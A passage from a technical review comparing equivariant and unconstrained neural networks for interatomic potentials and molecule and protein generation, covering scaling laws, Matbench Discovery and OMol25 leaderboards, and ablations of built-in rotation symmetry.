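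Kreiman and colleagues' billion-parameter transformer reached energy and force errors competitive with eSEN's for the same training compute. If the exponents 0.142 and 0.403 applied to unconstrained and equivariant networks in general, the transformer should have been far behind at that scale. The result shows that the architecture and training recipe can make a large difference, but not which design scales better beyond that point.

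Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out pretraining. The unconstrained Orb potentials first learn to remove random noise from atomic structures, then learn energies and forces. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that their results are not directly comparable with Orb's because Orb divides its compute between these two stages.

Both studies were also small by current standards. Brehmer and colleagues stopped at 10^19 FLOPs. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used only networks that fit on a single processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, and their largest eSEN model had 3.7 million parameters. Creed and colleagues write that robust scaling laws for interatomic potentials are comparatively under-explored, and that the choice between built-in and learned equivariance is still debated.

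### A test with more data but fixed networks

The closest comparison from 2026 gives a different ranking. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) trained three potentials on 10,000 to 1.16 million structures, mostly crystals. M3GNet uses only rotation-invariant quantities, MACE carries vectors, and PET is unconstrained. Bigi and colleagues had used the same PET configuration on a much larger dataset. All three potentials calculate forces as the slope of a predicted energy.

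Keane and colleagues kept the size of each network fixed and fitted the loss as a power law in the amount of training data plus a constant, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The table gives their results for randomly chosen training structures, with losses calculated from the fitted curves.

| Potential | Data exponent | Floor | Loss with 10,000 structures | Loss with 1.16 million structures |
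|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 0.21 | near 0 | 0.163 | 0.059 |
| MACE | 0.43 | 0.001 | 0.141 | 0.019 |
| PET | 0.64 | 0.011 | 0.094 | 0.015 |

The unconstrained network has the highest exponent and the lowest loss at every dataset size, while M3GNet, which has exact rotation symmetry, has the lowest exponent. Built-in symmetry therefore does not always make a learning curve steeper.

PET's exponent describes only the part of its loss above the floor, and near the end of the range the floor makes up most of the loss. It would therefore also be wrong to conclude from the exponent that PET learns fastest from additional data. Over the whole range, PET's loss falls by a factor of about 6 and MACE's by about 7, and PET's lead over MACE shrinks from 33% to 20%. Exponents fitted with different floors should be compared only alongside the losses.

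Keane and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the floor, because it depends on details of the fit and their data cover only two orders of magnitude. PET's floor may reflect the fixed size of the network, and a larger version might keep improving. The exponents also depend on how one selects the training structures. MACE's exponent ranged from 0.43 to 0.70 across ten selection methods, which is wider than the difference between MACE and PET under random selection.

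The study shows that an unconstrained network with a better design than Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's baseline can compete with an equivariant one over a wide range of dataset sizes. It doesn't test their claim about compute, because it used only one configuration of each network and did not look for the best size at each compute budget.

### How a small symmetry error can go with a large gap in loss

In Shen and colleagues' three unconstrained networks, the symmetry error soon fell to a few per cent of the loss or less, yet the scaling studies found gaps of a factor of two or more between equivariant and unconstrained networks. These findings are compatible because an equivariant network does not make the same predictions as the orbit average of an unconstrained one.

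Suppose the correct strength of a force is 1.00. In four orientations, an unconstrained network predicts 1.17, 1.23, 1.18 and 1.22 after we turn each prediction back to the original frame. The average is 1.20, which contributes 0.04 to the squared loss. The spread around the average contributes only 0.00065, or 1.6% of the total, so averaging the four predictions would still leave a loss of 0.04. An equivariant network predicts 1.14 in every orientation, so its squared loss is 0.0196, less than half the unconstrained network's.

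The unconstrained network in this example makes almost the same error in every orientation. It may have needed many of its training examples to learn one interaction in different orientations, or used some of its parameters to represent that interaction several times.

If an unconstrained network needs k times as many tokens to learn the same physics, the second term of its scaling law becomes k^β · B/D^β. With β = 0.38, k = 6 doubles this term, even if the network's predictions hardly depend on orientation. A constant k only shifts the curve, much as Brehmer and colleagues observed. If k grows as the network has to learn finer details, the two networks' curves diverge, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh observed.

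Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's averaging test supports this explanation. Averaging removes most of the asymmetry from the unconstrained network's predictions, but it lowered the loss only slightly. eSEN's fitted loss at 10^17 FLOPs was less than a quarter of the unconstrained network's, so nearly all of the gap must come from error that remains after averaging. The test does not separate the effect of the symmetry constraint from the effects of eSEN's greater depth and more detailed features.

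An unconstrained network with a small symmetry error can also have the lower loss. PET had a lower loss than MACE at every dataset size, although its predictions are only approximately symmetric. This asymmetry adds to its loss, so averaging its predictions over the symmetry group would leave its lead over MACE at least as large.

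## Interatomic potentials trained on millions of structures

Keane and colleagues compared PET with MACE on up to 1.16 million structures. Developers now train potentials on about a hundred times as many and submit them to public leaderboards, which score unconstrained and equivariant networks on the same tests.

### The data and the tests

The reference energies and forces come from density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for quantum-mechanical calculations on molecules and materials. DFT's running time typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a fast potential that reproduces its results makes much larger simulations possible.

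Most general-purpose potentials for materials learn from three collections of inorganic crystals. OMat24 contains 118 million DFT calculations, MPtrj contains 1.58 million structures based on 146,000 materials, and Alexandria is a large database that developers usually subsample. Together they provide about 113 million training structures. Models trained on all three usually have "OAM" in their names.

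For molecules, the usual datasets are SPICE, which covers drug-like molecules and peptides, and OMol25. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) introduced OMol25, whose training set has about 102 million structures, including biomolecules, electrolytes and metal complexes, and covers 83 elements.

Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) built the Matbench Discovery benchmark to test how well a model picks out stable crystals before anyone runs DFT on them. The model receives about 257,000 candidate crystals, moves the atoms of each one until the forces nearly vanish, and then predicts its energy.

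A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB whose energy is 0.50 eV per atom below that of the pure elements. A candidate A₃B has the same composition as a mixture with half its atoms in AB and half in pure A. That mixture lies 0.25 eV per atom below the pure elements, so A₃B must lie lower still to be stable. If DFT gives −0.24 eV per atom for A₃B and the model gives −0.27, the model wrongly predicts that A₃B is stable. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* specifies that the threshold comes from DFT energies, so a model's errors on A₃B can't cancel against its errors on AB.

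The leaderboard combines three results into one score:

score = 0.5 · F1 + 0.4 · (1 − κ/2) + 0.1 · (0.15 − d)/0.15.

F1, the score for the stability test, is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of crystals the model predicts to be stable that really are, and the share of stable crystals that it finds. κ is the relative error in the thermal conductivity calculated from the crystal's vibrations (phonons), and this error ranges from 0 to 2. The last term uses d, the average distance in ångströms between the model's relaxed structures and those from DFT.

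### How PET works

PET processes a structure in five steps:

1. Find each atom's neighbours. The largest PET model looks up to 10 Å away but uses a smaller radius in dense materials, so that most atoms have roughly 40 neighbours.
2. Turn each pair of an atom and a neighbour, called an edge, into a token. The token contains the vector from the atom to the neighbour and their chemical elements.
3. Run a standard transformer on the tokens around each atom, so that its edges exchange information through attention.
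4. Combine the token for the edge from atom i to atom j with the one for the edge from j to i. This passes information between neighbourhoods. The largest model goes through steps 3 and 4 five times.
5. Predict an energy for each atom and add the energies up. A separate output predicts three force components per atom directly.

PET has translation and permutation symmetry built in, but step 3 can break rotation symmetry. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* shows this with a simplified case. If the attention score between two edges were the dot product of their vectors, it would stay the same under rotation. But a transformer first multiplies the vectors by learned matrices, so the score stays the same only if those matrices combine to a multiple of the identity. If the combined matrix instead stretches the y-direction by 20%, two parallel edges of length 1 have a score of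 1.0 along the x-axis and 1.2 along the y-axis. PET has to learn to compensate for such differences.

Bigi and colleagues scaled PET up to 730 million parameters, about 24 times as many as the competing eSEN model. The difference in computation is smaller than that. A structure typically has 30 to 50 times as many edges as atoms, so they made the features of each atom four times as wide as those of each edge, which adds many parameters but hardly any running time.

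This model was trained in three stages, with random rotations and inversions throughout. It first spent ten epochs on OMat24 predicting forces directly, then five epochs learning conservative forces, calculated as the negative gradient of the energy. A final epoch added the other two datasets. Starting with direct forces saves time because training on conservative forces requires differentiating the network twice, once to get the forces and again to update the network's parameters. The direct outputs stay in the loss with a small weight during the later stages, so the finished model can output both kinds of force.

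Bigi and colleagues attribute PET's need for extra epochs to having to learn the symmetry, which it may only have to do once. When they fine-tuned a pretrained PET on a dataset less than a thousandth the size of OMat24, it nearly converged in 30 to 100 epochs, compared with 700 or more from scratch, and its errors were half as large. They suggest that the model keeps the symmetry it learned in pretraining. But it also learns a lot of chemistry in pretraining, and they didn't fine-tune an equivariant network for comparison.

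### PET against eSEN

On Matbench Discovery, PET and eSEN were almost tied at recognising stable crystals, with F1 scores of 0.924 and 0.925, and their structural errors were 0.060 and 0.061 Å. PET had a smaller thermal conductivity error, 0.119 compared with 0.170, which accounts for practically all of its lead in the combined score, 0.898 to 0.888.

PET's results use test-time averaging over a grid of rotations. Without it, PET's thermal conductivity error stayed at 0.119, but its structural error rose to 0.070 Å. The higher structural error alone would lower the combined score by about 0.007, or two thirds of PET's lead over eSEN. The benchmark therefore compares eSEN with a version of PET in which averaging has removed most of the remaining asymmetry.

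For SPICE, Bigi and colleagues trained a PET with 190 million parameters on conservative forces from the start. The table compares it with the larger of two eSEN models. Energy errors are in meV per atom and force errors in meV/Å.

| Test set | Energy, PET | Energy, eSEN | Force, PET | Force, eSEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubChem molecules | 0.09 | 0.15 | 3.53 | 4.21 |
| Small molecules | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
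| Pairs of small molecules | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 2.12 |
| Dipeptides | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.55 | 2.00 |
| Amino acids in water | 0.17 | 0.25 | 4.37 | 3.68 |
| Water | 0.13 | 0.15 | 3.05 | 2.50 |
| Larger drug-like molecules | 0.08 | 0.12 | 2.91 | 3.78 |

PET has a lower energy error than eSEN on every test set, but eSEN predicts forces better on the two sets that contain water. The ranking changes for the smaller models, where a PET with 14 million parameters had larger force errors than the smaller eSEN on six of the seven sets and larger energy errors on four. This would be expected if learning the symmetry takes up capacity that a large network can spare more easily, but Bigi and colleagues didn't match the two pairs of models for speed or size.

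They trained PET for three times as many epochs as eSEN's developers had used. They measured the finished PET model's speed on an A100 processor and took eSEN's from its developers' paper, which used the same hardware. From these speeds, they estimate that both models took about the same computation to train, which implies that PET takes about a third as long per epoch. They conclude that PET offers an excellent trade-off between accuracy and speed, but they expect further tuning and better software to shift the balance either way.

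### What the other unconstrained models give up

Several other potentials lack built-in rotation symmetry, but they differ in which constraints they keep. All the models in this table have permutation and translation symmetry built in.

| Model | Rotation symmetry | Energy conservation |
|---|---|---|
| PET | Learned from augmentation | Built in, with direct forces as an option |
| Orb-v3 | Learned, with a penalty on asymmetry | Depends on the version |
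| EScAIP | Learned only in the force output | Not built in |
| AllScAIP | Learned | Depends on the version |
| TransIP | Learned through an added objective | Built in |

Orb-v3's training loss includes a term that penalises any change in the predicted energy under a very small rotation. For an isolated molecule with conservative forces, this amounts to penalising forces that would make the molecule start spinning by itself.

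AllScAIP extends EScAIP, which uses attention only between nearby atoms, by adding attention between all the atoms in a structure. Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, tested its symmetry on 1,000 structures by comparing the forces before and after a random rotation. The cosine similarity, which measures agreement in direction, was 0.68 for an untrained network and 0.9999 after training on OMol25, the same as for the equivariant UMA. But a similarity of 0.9999 still allows the force's direction to be off by about 0.8 degrees, and the measure ignores changes in the force's strength. AllScAIP can therefore match UMA on this measure and still score near zero in a test of exact symmetry.

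Qu and colleagues conclude that built-in assumptions help small models and small datasets, and that the benefit shrinks or reverses at scale. They tested this by removing two optional features that give the attention layers angles and distances. In three of their four settings, which had 35 million parameters, only 4 million training structures, or both, removing both features raised the force error by 9 to 10%. In the fourth, with 85 million parameters and the full 102 million structures, the force error rose by only about 3%, and the energy error fell by 4%. The larger model also ran about 3.6 times as fast without the features.

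That is good evidence that a large network can work out angles and distances for itself. It is weaker evidence about rotation symmetry, because AllScAIP has to learn that symmetry with or without the optional features, and Qu and colleagues didn't train a version with the symmetry built in.

The comparison of AllScAIP with eSEN on OMol25 has a similar problem. Among models that predict forces directly, AllScAIP had the lower energy error (0.64 against 0.84 meV per atom), and eSEN had the lower force error (4.8 against 5.2 meV/Å). AllScAIP's lower energy error most likely comes from its attention between distant atoms. With that attention and the optional features removed, its energy error was 0.96 meV per atom, worse than eSEN's. GemNet-OC, whose features are invariant by construction, reached 0.66.

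TransIP uses no neighbour graph. Each atom is a token that attends to every other atom. Subtracting the average position from all coordinates provides translation symmetry. The plain transformer that Kreiman and colleagues scaled to a billion parameters also has no graph, so it has to learn which atoms affect each other as well as how rotation works.

TransIP's extra objective concerns the internal code f(m) that the transformer computes for a molecule m. A small network T receives this code and a rotation g, and tries to predict the code of the rotated molecule. Training reduces

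|f(gm) − T(g, f(m))|²

along with the errors in energy and forces. The designer doesn't have to decide in advance how a rotation should change the code.

*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* compares TransIP, which adds an extra training objective, with ordinary augmentation, using transformers with 14 million parameters trained for five epochs. With 1 million molecules, the extra objective reduced the force error from 600 to 255 meV/Å and the energy error from 120 to 58 meV per atom. With 4 million molecules, the two methods had about the same energy error, but TransIP still predicted forces better.

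These networks were far from fully trained. Even the better force error is about 30 times that of a small conservative eSEN on OMol25. Five epochs of augmentation cover only five orientations of each molecule, so augmentation had little chance to work. The extra objective also takes more computation per step, because it processes each molecule in two orientations. The experiment therefore shows that the objective speeds up early training per epoch, but not that augmentation would stay behind in a long run like PET's.

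### The equivariant competitors

Equivariant potentials differ mainly in how they trade the number of layers against the complexity of each layer. NequIP uses many layers with simple messages, each involving one neighbour. MACE uses two layers but multiplies up to three sets of neighbour features together, so a single message can describe how several atoms are arranged. GRACE follows a similar approach, and its largest model has three layers and multiplies up to four sets. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, from GRACE's developers, points out that fewer layers mean less computation for models of comparable size.

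eSEN has ten layers in its leaderboard version. UMA, which shares its architecture, contains many alternative sets of weights, called experts, and blends them once for each structure according to properties of the whole structure. The medium-sized UMA therefore has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million at a time. Training it took 129,024 hours on H200 processors, nearly 15 years' work for a single one.

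*DPA4* (2026) describes an equivariant network designed to need much less computation. Like eSEN and UMA, it aligns each pair of atoms with an axis. In eSEN, each tensor order of the edge information, such as the vector part, can multiply only the same order of the neighbour's features. DPA4 lets every order multiply every other, as the full tensor product does, but limits the number of weights. It also learns conservative forces from the start, using code that makes such training three times as fast.

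On SPICE, a DPA4 model with 8.8 million parameters had 39% lower energy errors and 36% lower force errors than the best published model in the comparison. On OMol25, a version with 25 million parameters predicted both energies and forces more accurately than the medium-sized UMA, with less than a tenth of the training computation reported for an earlier version of that UMA. Equivariant models therefore don't necessarily need as much training computation as UMA.

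### The leaderboards in late 2026

PET reached first place on Matbench Discovery early in the year, as EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) announced in February, but by late November it was eighth. The table gives the positions of some leading models. All were trained on OMat24, MPtrj and Alexandria, although Orb-v3 used a larger share of Alexandria.

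| Position | Model | Rotation symmetry | Parameters (millions) | F1 | κ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DPA-4.1 (Max) | Built in | 99 | 0.933 | 0.090 | 0.910 |
| 6 | EquiformerV3 | Built in | 30 | 0.931 | 0.118 | 0.902 |
| 7 | GRACE-3L | Built in | 42 | 0.925 | 0.121 | 0.900 |
| 8 | PET | Learned | 730 | 0.924 | 0.119 | 0.898 |
| 9 | DPA-4.1 (Air) | Built in | 5 | 0.921 | 0.136 | 0.893 |
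| 11 | eSEN | Built in | 30 | 0.925 | 0.170 | 0.888 |
| 13 | NequIP (XL) | Built in | 32 | 0.906 | 0.125 | 0.886 |
| 19 | Orb-v3 | Learned | 26 | 0.905 | 0.210 | 0.861 |

Another version of the largest DPA-4.1, which had extra training on data about crystal vibrations, came first with 0.913. A model called Prophet, which trained on almost three times as many structures as PET, came second with 0.912. The extra data make both results harder to compare with PET's.

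Scores near the top are close together, with PET only 0.012 behind the best model trained on the same data. PET is ten months newer than eSEN, so Bigi and colleagues were partly comparing a new model with an older one. Equivariant models improved in the same period, and several have since overtaken PET.

Energy conservation makes a much larger difference to the score. Meta's eqV2 M is equivariant to rotation but predicts forces directly. Its F1 is 0.917, close to PET's, but its thermal conductivity error is 1.77 out of a possible 2, so it ranks 42nd, with a score of 0.558. An older Orb model with direct forces has a similar error of 1.73. The vibrations depend on how the forces change when atoms move slightly, so inconsistent forces can make them badly wrong. Direct forces do not always produce such large errors. PET's direct forces gave an error of 0.20 with rotational averaging and 0.22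 without, even though they guarantee neither rotation symmetry nor energy conservation.

The ranking is less clear for molecules. FAIR Chemistry, Meta's leaderboard for OMol25, evaluates models on energies, forces and seven practical tasks, such as predicting how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. In February 2026, GemNet-OC had the lowest error in total energy, 34.5 meV, but AllScAIP, with 35.9 meV, predicted forces more accurately.

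In Qu and colleagues' comparison on the seven tasks, AllScAIP had the best average rank, although it came first in only one. On that task, which involves pulling molecules apart or pushing them together, its error was 10 meV, compared with 110 meV for eSEN and 138 meV for the medium-sized UMA. UMA was better at comparing different shapes of the same molecule, with an error of 2.5 meV against AllScAIP's 5.0 meV. As with the energies, AllScAIP gains most where distant atoms matter.

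PET has been less impressive on OMol25 than on crystals. Bigi and colleagues report a force error of 7.1 meV/Å for their large conservative model on the public validation data, without rotational averaging, while Qu and colleagues' conservative AllScAIP reached 5.8 meV/Å. Bigi and colleagues say that more training would have helped PET but that they ran out of computing resources.

### Why a near-tie doesn't measure the value of symmetry

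The models in the table were trained on nearly the same structures, but they differ in architecture, size and training time. PET and eSEN differ in whether they enforce rotation symmetry, but also in how far information can travel between atoms, how atoms exchange it, the number of training epochs, and whether predictions are averaged afterwards. If PET's extra capacity offset a disadvantage from having to learn the symmetry, the two models would appear tied.

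Models trained only on MPtrj show how much these other choices matter. DPA4, eSEN and an early MACE all enforce rotation symmetry and learned from the same 1.58 million structures, yet they scored 0.842, 0.797 and 0.637. This range is about 17 times the gap between PET and the best model trained on the same data as PET. On SPICE, MACE's force errors were also three to five times eSEN's, a much larger difference than any between eSEN and PET.

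The amount of computation does not fully explain these differences either. *DPA4* estimates how many days each MPtrj model would take to train on a single A100 processor, using theoretical speeds to adjust for different hardware. The second-largest DPA4 needed 31 days to reach a score of 0.829, while eSEN needed 335 days to reach 0.797. A developer who replaced eSEN with an unconstrained network and saw a similar improvement might easily attribute it to removing the symmetry constraint.

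PET's leaderboard results show that an ordinary transformer can come close to the best equivariant models when trained on about 100 million structures. An equivariant network given the same care and computation might still benefit from its symmetry. The leaderboard doesn't allow a fair comparison on smaller datasets, because the entries trained only on MPtrj include no unconstrained model with conservative forces.

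### Properties with more complicated symmetries

Many useful properties have more complicated symmetries than energies and forces do. A molecule's polarisability, which describes how an electric field distorts its electrons, has parts of angular order 0 and 2. The shielding tensor that determines a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum also has a part that transforms differently under reflection. Descriptions of the electron density can require angular order 6 or higher.

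Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, argue that predicting equivariant properties exposes a weakness in common equivariant designs. High tensor orders take a lot of computation, so designers usually stop at order 4 or below and build higher orders by multiplying lower ones, which fails for some highly symmetric arrangements of atoms.

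A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose an atom has four identical neighbours at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A network describes their directions by adding up cos θ over the neighbours, then cos 2θ, and so on. The sums for orders 1, 2 and 3 are all zero, and so are the matching sums of sines. The first nonzero sum is at order 4, where the cosines add up to 4. A network that stops at order 3 has only zeros to multiply, so it can't produce an order-4 output, however long it trains. The same happens in three dimensions to an atom with six neighbours in an octahedron, a common arrangement in crystals.

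Real atoms are rarely in perfectly symmetric positions. If the neighbours are slightly displaced, the low-order sums are small but not zero, and the network has to multiply them by very large, rapidly changing factors to get the right answer. This may work on the training data but fail on other structures.

Abbott and colleagues tested this on slightly disordered gold crystals. The targets, which had angular orders up to 6, were parts of the electronic Hamiltonian, a table of numbers used to calculate the electrons' energies. They trained MACE on one 64-atom structure and tested it on 99 others. When MACE carried tensor features of at least the target's order, it learned the target and generalised. When it had to build the target from products of lower orders, it fitted the training structure but often did no better on the others than predicting zero. If those products could not form the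 target, MACE could not fit even the training structure.

This problem comes from cutting off the tensor order, not from exact symmetry itself. A MACE model with high enough order worked even with no more parameters than the smallest PET. But high-order features take more time and memory, whereas the amount of computation in PET's hidden layers doesn't depend on the target's angular order.

PET has difficulties of its own with such targets, because its final linear layer must extract every part of a property from one shared set of features. Abbott and colleagues therefore gave each part its own small network between the shared features and the output, so each could specialise. Larger PET models were more accurate and closer to exact symmetry.

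They applied the method to dipoles, polarisabilities, NMR shielding and electron densities. PET matched or improved on the reference models that other groups had released, ran faster, and needed less memory than the equivariant ones. Its predictions gave accurate infrared and Raman spectra, which show how molecules absorb and scatter light. DFT calculations also finished sooner when they started from the predicted electron densities. Here too, the comparison is between finished models from different groups. Of these tests, only the gold experiment matched the two designs for number of parameters.

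## Generating molecules and proteins without built-in rotation symmetry

Developers have given up built-in rotation symmetry more readily in generative models than in interatomic potentials. One reason is that a simulation requires the right forces for a structure in any orientation, while the orientation of a newly generated molecule usually doesn't matter to the user.

### Symmetry of a distribution

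Most recent generators of molecules and proteins use diffusion or the closely related flow matching. During training, developers add random noise to the coordinates of real structures, and a network called the denoiser learns to recover the originals. To generate a structure, the model starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser over many small steps.

A generator's output distribution is rotation invariant when the model is equally likely to produce a molecule in any orientation. Formally, p(Rx) = p(x) for every rotation R, where p(x) is the probability density of producing the coordinates x.

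The usual way to guarantee this, as Ding and Hofmann (2025) explain in *Scalable Non-Equivariant 3D Molecule Generation via Rotational Alignment*, combines symmetric noise with an equivariant denoiser. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so the starting distribution q satisfies q(Rz) = q(z). With an equivariant denoiser, the probability of a step from z to z′ equals that of the rotated step from Rz to Rz′. The density after one step is then

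q′(Rz′) = ∫ p(Rz′ | Rz) q(Rz) dz = ∫ p(z′ | z) q(z) dz = q′(z′).

The first equality replaces z by Rz in the integral, which leaves its value unchanged because rotation preserves volume. Each step therefore turns one invariant distribution into another, and so does the whole process. A denoiser trained with augmentation satisfies the condition on the steps only approximately, so its final distribution is approximately invariant. Both kinds of model usually handle translation by centring the atoms, as TransIP does.

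### Why the orientation seldom matters

An oxygen molecule has two atoms about 1.21 ångströms apart. If a generator always places them along the x-axis at this distance, its distribution isn't invariant to rotation, but every molecule it produces is correct. Ding and Hofmann argue on these grounds that a good generator doesn't need an invariant distribution. Only the total probability of a molecule over all its orientations matters, however unevenly the model spreads that probability among them.

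A user can also make the distribution exactly invariant by randomly rotating each generated molecule. Unlike averaging predictions at test time, this takes no extra runs of the network. But rotation doesn't change distances, so it can't correct a generator that places the same two atoms 1.21 ångströms apart when they lie along the x-axis and 1.40 when they lie along the y-axis. Asymmetry in the generator does harm when it distorts the molecules' shapes or changes how often each molecule appears.

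Joshi makes a similar point about the intermediate steps. It may not matter if the denoiser turns two rotated copies of the same noise into different molecules, as long as both are physically plausible. Force prediction is different because each structure has only one correct set of forces.

Orientation matters more when the user supplies part of the structure. If a drug is designed to fit a pocket in a protein, rotating the pocket has to rotate the drug with it. Chemists also ask for variations on a known molecule, and they would not want the suggestions to depend on how the file orients that molecule. Handedness also matters, because no rotation turns a molecule into its mirror image, and the two can have different effects in the body.

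### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2 built rotation symmetry into its structure module, the part of the network that produced the three-dimensional structure. The module gave each amino acid a local frame, with its own position and orientation, and described the side chains by the twist angles of their bonds.

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced that module with a diffusion model that works directly on atom coordinates, without frames or equivariant layers. It is trained on randomly rotated and shifted structures. Most of the network, called the trunk, never receives the coordinates of the structure it has to predict, so it is mainly the diffusion module that has to learn the symmetry. Each step of initial training uses 256 inputs and 12,288 noisy structures, or 48 per input. The network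 can therefore train on many orientations of a structure without rerunning the trunk for each one.

Abramson and colleagues' reasons have more to do with chemistry and simplicity than with scaling. AlphaFold 3 also predicts the structures of DNA, RNA, ions and small drug molecules, and frames and twist angles designed for amino acids become complicated when applied to arbitrary molecules. Removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module had only a modest effect on accuracy. Diffusion also produces sharply defined bonds even when the overall shape is uncertain, so the developers could drop the penalties that AlphaFold 2 needed to keep bonds realistic. They found that the architecture didn't need rotation or translation symmetry, and left both out to simplify it.

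AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessor at predicting proteins and how they bind to each other. But besides removing built-in rotation symmetry, Abramson and colleagues switched to generative training, simplified how the network uses related protein sequences, and added structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold to the training data. They report no experiment that changes only the rotation symmetry, so the improvement shows that a leading structure predictor can work without built-in symmetry, but not that removing it improved accuracy.

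*Deep Learning for Protein Complex Prediction and Design* (2026) goes further, stating that AlphaFold 2's ablations (tests in which its developers removed one component at a time) showed that equivariance contributed little to final performance. Abramson and colleagues' description is narrower, since a simpler structure module isn't necessarily less symmetric. The newer design is still in use. For example, *Blitz* (2026) presents a way to speed up the diffusion modules of AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, another structure predictor.

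On a benchmark of small molecules bound to proteins, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had a chirality error, although the network receives reference structures with the correct handedness. A network with exact rotation symmetry could make the same mistake, so this figure doesn't measure rotation error.

### Large generators for molecules and proteins

Abramson and colleagues cite researchers at Apple as having reached a similar conclusion about symmetry with an earlier model, Molecular Conformer Fields. The researchers introduced it in 2023, in a paper later retitled *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*. The model receives a molecule's atoms and bonds and generates its conformers, the three-dimensional shapes the molecule can take.

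*Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (Frank, Ripken and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest version of Molecular Conformer Fields (242 million parameters) with ET-Flow, an equivariant model (8.3 million parameters), on drug-like molecules. Two shapes count as matching if the root-mean-square distance between their atoms is within 0.75 ångströms. Molecular Conformer Fields found 84.7% of the reference shapes, compared with 79.6% for ET-Flow, but only 66.8% of the shapes it generated matched a reference, compared with 75.2% for ET-Flow. Molecular Conformer Fields also gave worse estimates of the molecules' energies, with a median error of 0.68 kcal/mol compared with 0.18 for ET-Flow.

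The missing symmetry probably doesn't explain this lack of precision. Frank and colleagues' own 28-million-parameter model also lacks built-in rotation symmetry, yet it reached an energy error of 0.16 kcal/mol, and 77.8% of its shapes matched a reference.

Proteína, whose symmetry error Shen and colleagues tracked during training, generates protein backbones. In *Proteína*, Geffner, Didi and colleagues (2025) built versions with more than 400 million parameters, over five times as many as the earlier generator RFDiffusion. Their largest dataset contains about 21 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, 35 times as many as the largest dataset for earlier generators of this kind. They chose a plain transformer because transformers had scaled well for images. They also represented each amino acid by a single point instead of a frame, which avoids defining a diffusion process for rotations.

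Geffner and colleagues report that Proteína achieved the best results at the time for backbone generation, a task equivariant networks had dominated until then. Its lead was clearest on long proteins of up to 800 amino acids. But Proteína also had more data, more parameters, labels for the type of protein fold, and new ways of steering the sampling. Like AlphaFold 3, it shows that large generators can work well without built-in symmetry. Measuring how much built-in symmetry affects performance requires experiments that keep the rest of the model the same.

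### Changing only how the network encodes positions

Frank and colleagues come close to such an experiment with DiTMC, a diffusion transformer for generating conformers. They kept most of the design fixed and gave the network the atoms' positions in three ways. The absolute version receives raw coordinates. The relative version receives the vectors between pairs of atoms, which builds in translation symmetry. The equivariant version splits these vectors into lengths and directions and carries scalars and vectors through its layers. The absolute and relative versions learn rotation symmetry from augmentation.

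The table shows two tests. On QM9's small molecules, the versions have between 8.6 and 9.6 million parameters, and each trained for 250 epochs. On the drug-like molecules, Frank and colleagues used versions with about 30 million parameters and trained each for nine days on one H100 processor. "Found" is the share of reference shapes that a generated shape matches, and "correct" is the share of generated shapes that match a reference. The limit for a match is stricter for QM9, at 0.5 ångströms. The last column gives the average distance from a generated shape to the nearest reference.

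| Molecules | Position encoding | Epochs | Found (%) | Correct (%) | Distance (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | Absolute | 250 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 0.085 |
| QM9 | Relative | 250 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 0.080 |
| QM9 | Equivariant | 250 | 95.7 | 93.4 | 0.089 |
| Drug-like | Absolute | 50 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 0.470 |
| Drug-like | Equivariant | 10 | 80.8 | 76.4 | 0.491 |

On QM9, the equivariant version seems to produce more shapes that are nearly perfect and also more bad ones. Its median distance from the reference shapes is the lowest of the three, at 0.032 ångströms compared with 0.035 and 0.037, but its mean distance is the highest and the smallest share of its samples falls within the limit. Frank and colleagues conclude that equivariance makes the samples more faithful to the reference shapes, but on QM9 this is true only of the typical sample.

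Built-in rotation symmetry probably benefits the most accurate samples because it helps at the end of generation, when almost all the noise is gone. Frank and colleagues found that the versions without it had a higher loss at that stage. A small asymmetry hardly matters early on, when the denoiser can only estimate the rough shape, but it matters more near the end, when the denoiser has to place atoms to within hundredths of an ångström. Symmetry error also made up a larger share of Proteína's loss late in the process than at the start.

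Each training step took the equivariant version 3.6 times as long as the absolute version at the smaller size, and 4.6 times as long at the larger. On the drug-like molecules, the equivariant version therefore completed 10 epochs in the time the absolute version took to complete 50. It still found slightly more of the reference shapes, but a larger share of the absolute version's shapes were correct, so the two performed about equally well for equal training time. When generating samples with the larger models, each step took 4.4 times as long with built-in symmetry, which favours the absolute version in everyday use.

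### Aligning the molecules instead

Augmentation shows the network every orientation. Ding and Hofmann do the opposite and turn the molecules so that they become as easy as possible to learn. Their method has two stages:

1. A small network chooses a rotation for each molecule. An autoencoder then compresses the rotated molecule into a latent code and reconstructs it. The two networks train together, so the first learns to choose orientations that make reconstruction easier.
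2. An ordinary diffusion model learns to generate these latent codes, and the decoder turns each new code into a molecule.

The decoder must not be equivariant. If both it and the encoder were, rotating the molecule would rotate its reconstruction in the same way and leave the error unchanged, so the first network would have nothing to learn from. A new molecule has no original orientation, so it doesn't need to be rotated back at the end. Canonicalisation for force prediction does need that last step, because the forces have to match the original orientation.

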